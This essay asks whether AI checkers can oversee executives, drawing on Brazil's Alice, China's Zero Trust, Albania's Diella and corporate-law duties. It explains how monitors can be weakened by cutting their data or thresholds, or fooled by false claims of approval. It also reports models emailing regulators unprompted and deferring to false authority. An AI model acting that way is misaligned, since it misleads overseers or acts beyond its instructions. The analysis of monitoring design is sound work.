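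*Ontology-Guided Multi-Agent Extraction of Evaluation Objects from Academic Review Texts* (2026) compares the effects of using several agents and using written rules more directly than Project Vend could. It describes a system that identifies what Chinese academic reviews are evaluating and sorts it into categories. Separate agents find candidates, check their categories and review the result, all using detailed definitions of what belongs in each category. On a strict measure that requires both the item and its category to be right, a single prompt scored 57.4% with the definitions and 53.5% without them. The full system did better than either, but the agents could not make up for missing definitions when the categories were easy to confuse. For the online shop, this suggests writing down what counts as proof of damage before asking a second agent to judge whether the first has seen enough.

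## Can an AI oversee executives?

An online shop's AI refund agent can't choose or switch off the system that checks it, but the shop's chief executive can probably do both with the system that checks her. She may sign the contract with the vendor, decide which records the system can read, set the amount above which it flags a payment, and receive its reports. If she dislikes the results, she can end the contract and give cost as the reason.

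Suppose a shop's chief executive approves inflated payments to a supplier that her brother owns. An AI checker that reads only the shop's accounts would not detect the family connection. It might detect it with access to the public company register, but she decides whether to pay for that access. If the checker flags the payments anyway, its report may go to the finance director, who depends on her for his job.

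An executive who wants to weaken an AI monitor can raise its alert thresholds or drop its vendor, but honest executives also do these things to reduce false alarms or save money. Either change is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing, and a board would find it hard to tell afterwards why it was made.

### What 99.99% integrity would require

Gooen asks what it would take for a team of 20 people to maintain 99.99% integrity, never accepting a bribe or intentionally deceiving anyone, and considers this impractical with human oversight alone. He doesn't define the percentage. One reasonable definition is a 99.99% chance that the team goes a year without any undetected serious misconduct.

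Assume that each person has a 1% chance of serious misconduct in a year, independently of the others. If the checker catches a share c of cases, the chance of at least one undetected case is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.01 × (1 − c))²⁰

| Catch rate | Chance of an undetected case in a year |
|---|---|
| 0% (no checker) | 18.2% |
| 50% | 9.5% |
| 89% | 2.2% |
| 99% | 0.2% |
| 99.95% | 0.01% |

To meet the target, the checker has to catch about 99.95% of cases. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. At that rate, the team would have an undetected case about once in 46 years, compared with once in five or six years without a checker, but the risk would still be more than 200 times Gooen's target. The 89% is also a generous estimate here, because those commands were plainly dangerous and nobody was trying to hide them from the checker.

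Two checkers with unrelated errors could meet the target of catching 99.95% of misconduct if each caught about 97.8%. Proving that a single checker meets the target would be difficult, because a company would have to test it on about 6,000 cases of misconduct without a miss to be 95% confident.

Missing records limit what the checker can catch, however good the model is, so an executive who controls the data also controls that limit. If one case in ten leaves no trace in anything the checker can read, the catch rate can't exceed 90%, and the yearly chance of an undetected case can't fall below about 2%.

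Monitoring might also deter misconduct. With a catch rate of 89%, the team would meet the target if each person's yearly chance of misconduct fell from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 22,000. Some deterrence is likely, but a fall that large would be extraordinary.

### Brazil's tender checker

The best-documented systems check public officials. Of these, Brazil's Alice has the most useful figures. It reads tenders, the documents that invite companies to bid for public contracts. The Controladoria-Geral da União (CGU), the federal government's internal audit body, created it in 2014.

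*ALICE*, by Borges, Belga and colleagues, describes software that collects about 500 tenders a day, searches their text for clauses that restrict competition, checks suppliers against dozens of government databases, and compares prices with past purchases. It emails its findings to auditors and other officials, and the auditors confirm or reject the suspicions. An audit that starts from an alert can take as little as eight days, while a conventional one takes 400 on average, so auditors can often intervene before anyone signs a contract.

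*Estudo sobre a eficácia e a eficiência do uso da ferramenta Alice*, by CGU auditors Dantas and Martins, followed up the 17 alerts that auditors had examined at three state-owned technology companies in 2021. Only four were well founded, and the CGU was still reviewing one of those. Precision was about 24%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 7% to 50%. One likely reason for the low precision is that state-owned companies follow a different procurement law from the rest of the government, and Alice's tests didn't allow for it. The study covered only alerts, so it can't show how many bad tenders Alice missed.

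Even with so many false alarms, the checks paid for themselves. The companies changed three of the tenders on the auditors' advice, and the CGU recorded a benefit of R$18.4 million, about 90% of it from one data centre. Checking an alert takes one auditor up to seven working days, while the benefit equalled about 60 years of an auditor's salary.

The national figures are larger but harder to interpret. In 2020, 1,276 alerts led to 77 preventive audits and to the suspension or cancellation of tenders worth R$718 million. In 2024, according to Jornal Panorama Minas, Alice analysed 118,069 purchases, and the audits that followed saved R$257 million. The *Relatório de Gestão* (2026) of the Controladoria-Geral da União (CGU) reports that Alice contributed to benefits of R$2.98 billion in 2025, after the CGU connected it to the federal purchasing system so that managers could check their own tenders.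 The 2024 and 2025 figures may not count the same things, and the CGU is estimating the value of its own tool.

Menezes (2021), in *Inteligência artificial para identificação de indícios de fraude e corrupção*, studied tenders that the Alice system had flagged for Brazil's federal audit court between 2017 and 2020. Managers corrected or cancelled the tenders, which avoided R$291 million of improper spending. Only one tender led to a case against officials, which involved three people and was still open when Menezes wrote. She concluded that the study had not shown Alice to be effective at directly identifying fraud or corruption, since many of the problems came from mistakes.

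This is good evidence that automated checks can improve purchasing, but weak evidence that they catch corrupt officials and almost no evidence about senior leaders. Alice also has advantages that a company's checker would lack. The officials who write the tenders don't run it, and it reads documents that they have to publish anyway. Even so, the CGU stopped using it for a time in 2016 because of technical and organisational problems, and Borges and colleagues consider senior management's backing critical to its later success.

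### Checking officials in China

*Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* (Chen) describes a more ambitious system, which the South China Morning Post reported on in early 2019. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's disciplinary bodies developed Zero Trust to look for signs of corruption in officials' work and private lives. It could compare more than 150 protected databases and detect, for example, that an official's relative had bought a car or bid for a government contract. When the estimated chance of corruption passed a set level, it alerted the authorities.

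Zero Trust had helped catch 8,721 officials since 2012. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. Chen doesn't give the total number of alerts, so readers cannot calculate the system's precision. Much of the account also relies on unnamed researchers and officials. One researcher admitted that the system was poor at explaining how it reached its conclusions. A disciplinary official said that his staff verified every result and that people always made the final decision.

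The system covered only 30 counties and cities, mostly poor and far from the centres of power. A researcher said this was to avoid large-scale resistance, especially from the most powerful officials. Several local governments, including those of Mayang county and the city of Huaihua, switched it off anyway. They didn't answer requests for comment, but one researcher suggested that they might not be comfortable with the technology. Some officials also questioned whether any law allowed a machine to read such sensitive data, which is a fair objection whatever their motives.

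The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*, a Reuters story from early 2026, describes a later case involving an administrator of state assets in Zhejiang province. Investigators detained him in January 2025 after AI flagged possible misconduct in several tenders. They found that he had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders to pay off members of the review committees, and a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The account comes from a state television series about corrupt officials, whose producers had little reason to feature people the AI had flagged by mistake.

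### Outside checkers and an AI minister

A checker is more independent when the people it monitors have no say in running it. Rosie, an AI system from the Brazilian civic project Serenata de Amor, checks the expense claims of members of Congress and publishes the ones that look suspicious. Its data and software are public, so politicians can't quietly change its settings. But Rosie can't compel anyone to respond. HackerNoon's *How an artificial intelligence project is helping* reports that its findings at first went to the lower house, which forwarded them to the politicians concerned. The article doesn't show how many of the suspicious claims turned out to be improper.

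Albania has gone furthest in giving an AI a formal title. It launched Diella as a chatbot in January 2025 and made it a cabinet minister later that year. Prime minister Edi Rama has said Diella will eventually help monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that, by August 2026, the government had still not fully explained how Diella would do this. Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026) reports that in November Rama presented a new procurement system in which AI will analyse risk. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* adds that people will keep making the decisions. These are plans, so there are no flagged tenders to assess yet.

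Prosecutors have accused senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks. *Shqipëria krijoi Diellën për ta luftuar korrupsionin* reports that the agency also controls Diella. Nobody had been indicted by August 2026, and Diella's development was not among the tenders in question. *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement, which goes well beyond what prosecutors have established. The investigation shows why a government shouldn't let one agency buy technology, run the system that checks procurement, and avoid that system's checks.

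Companies have done less that outsiders can evaluate. In 2024, for instance, the Abu Dhabi conglomerate IHC announced an AI observer for its board, but an observer that supplies analysis to directors doesn't necessarily check their conduct.

### Would an AI report misconduct accurately?

Alice mostly compares documents with rules and databases. A language model that reads an executive's messages would also have to judge intentions, and could easily mistake a joke for a plan or a lawful discount for a bribe.

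Some models have reported misconduct without anyone asking them to. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes a test in which the model found evidence of falsified drug trials and emailed US regulators. Its instructions had encouraged it to act boldly. Anthropic warned that such behaviour could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information. The company later found such errors in its work on Petri, a tool for testing models, when some models tried to report organisations for harmless acts such as putting sugar in sweets or releasing clean water into the sea.

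Models can also defer too much. The AI manager in the Wall Street Journal's office shop gave way to a false claim about who controlled the business, and the agents in Strange Loop Canon's simulated company left the official record uncorrected despite decisive evidence against it. An executive could get a payment past a checker like this without threatening it, just by falsely saying that the board had approved the payment.

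These situations were mostly invented, and none of the tests measured both a catch rate and a false-alarm rate on real company records. A company could measure both by giving the checker files from closed investigations, mixed with innocent cases that look similar. It could also test whether the checker defers to seniority by changing only the rank of the person involved. If the checker flags a payment to a relative when a clerk approves it but not when the chief executive does, it isn't fit to oversee her.

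A false accusation against an executive is more serious than a wrongly blocked refund, which wastes some of a customer's time, because a rumour of fraud can end a career or move a share price. The checker should therefore send the documents and the rule they seem to break, and leave any finding of guilt to a person who has heard the executive's side.

### Taking the checker out of the executive's hands

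US law already deals with a similar problem in auditing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the audit committee of a listed company's board to appoint, pay and oversee the outside auditor, and to have a procedure for handling complaints about accounting. The committee's members must be independent of management. A company could give the same committee control of the AI checker's contract and budget, so that the chief executive couldn't cancel either.

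The reports could then go straight to the committee. This would put little confidential information at risk, but part-time directors may lack the time to follow up many alerts, and some may owe their seats to the chief executive. Reporting to a regulator would be more independent but would put much more confidential information at risk, because executives' messages contain takeover plans, trade secrets and legal advice. The regulator might also have to investigate every false alarm. A compromise would be to notify the regulator only when the committee hasn't answered a serious alert within, say, 30 days.

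Somebody outside management also needs to control the settings of the AI that checks executives. The company could require both an independent director and an outside auditor to approve any change to the thresholds, the data sources or the list of people the AI covers. Legitimate changes would then take longer, so a badly configured system might produce false alarms for weeks. The company would still be paying the auditor, so this would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it.

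Where possible, the checker should get its data directly from the source. A payment record from the bank is harder for an executive to influence than a monthly summary from her own staff. Direct access to private messages would do far more harm, because the checker would also read about employees' illnesses, union activity and complaints about their managers. People who know that software reads everything may stop putting their doubts in writing, which would damage trust and deprive the checker of some of its best evidence.

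Protected logs help show whether anyone has interfered. One common design gives each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the previous code, so the codes no longer match if someone alters an old entry. If an outside custodian regularly receives the latest code, the company can't change earlier entries unnoticed, and the custodian never has to see the confidential records. But an event that nobody recorded won't appear in the log. Hackers and opponents in a lawsuit also have reason to seek the full records.

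Finally, the company could let the chief executive pause the checker in an emergency but have the software notify every director immediately. She may have good reasons for pausing it, such as a data leak, but she would at least have to explain them while the directors could still intervene.

I would start with a narrow set of transactions, such as payments to directors' relatives, executives' expenses and contracts awarded without competition. These leave structured records, and checking them requires little reading of private messages. But an AI that checked only these transactions would miss an executive who lies to the board about a product's safety.

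### What directors can leave to an AI

In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, only natural persons can be directors. The state's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on reports from officers and employees, or on outside experts the company chose with reasonable care. The law doesn't mention AI. An AI checker's output might count as a company record or as part of an officer's report, but a board would have a stronger claim to protection if a qualified person had tested the checker and presented its findings.

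Directors of Delaware companies also have a duty of oversight, which dates from the Caremark decision of 1996. They can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting problems, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after a fatal listeria outbreak. The complaint supported an inference that the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety.

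An AI checker could help a board meet the first part of this duty but make the second part riskier. If the log shows that directors received a warning about the chief executive and did nothing, they can hardly claim ignorance, so some boards may prefer not to have such a record. Others may receive so many false alarms that they overlook a real one, which would look more like carelessness than bad faith. Delaware companies can, and often do, protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, so a director who chose a checker sensibly and read its reports would probably not be personally liable for a fraud it missed.

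British directors have less protection. The Companies Act 2006 requires them to exercise independent judgement and reasonable care, skill and diligence. A company can insure its directors against claims for negligence, but it can't exempt them from liability. After a trader's hidden losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, a judge disqualified three of its former directors and held that directors must still supervise the tasks they delegate.

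That case concerned delegation to people, but the same reasoning would probably apply to software. A British board could use an AI checker to decide which payments to investigate. It would be taking a risk if it dismissed an executive based only on the checker's output, or if no director understood what the checker could and couldn't detect. In both countries, directors are accountable for how they use the checker, and the company may have a separate claim against the vendor if the product didn't perform as the contract required.

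### Who gains power from the checker?

Critics could argue that an AI checker would entrench the power of whoever configures it. That person decides what counts as misconduct, whose messages the checker reads and who learns the results. A chief executive could use it to watch her rivals and exempt her friends, and point to a clean report as proof of her honesty. A human compliance officer who received such instructions might refuse, resign or go to the press, whereas an AI system may follow them. Its verdicts may also seem more neutral than those of a loyal subordinate.

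Private warnings add to this power. A computer scientist told Chen that, under Zero Trust, a superior could contact a suspected official early and perhaps save him from worse mistakes. This may be humane, but it also leaves the superior with damaging information about someone who now owes him a favour. The system monitored officials in remote counties but not the most powerful officials, which fits the same argument.

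Defenders can reply that executives already have these powers over human staff. They can choose the head of internal audit, limit an investigation and bury a report, often without leaving a trace. An AI checker's instructions are written down, so a second party can read them, compare them with last month's version and run the same records through its own copy of the checker. In Brazil, both the CGU, which belongs to the executive branch, and the federal audit court use Alice, so if a minister persuaded one body to ignore a tender, the other could still flag it.

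The reply is persuasive only when the second party is independent and can see the settings. A company would have a reason to keep them confidential, because publishing them could help people get around the system. Dantas and Martins withheld details of Alice's tests for the same reason. The company could still show its settings to an auditor bound to secrecy.

Such arrangements are weakest in a company whose founder holds most of the votes. The founder can replace the independent directors, and the new directors can replace the auditor and the checker. Only someone the founder can't dismiss, such as a regulator or a major lender, could keep the checker running against the founder's wishes.
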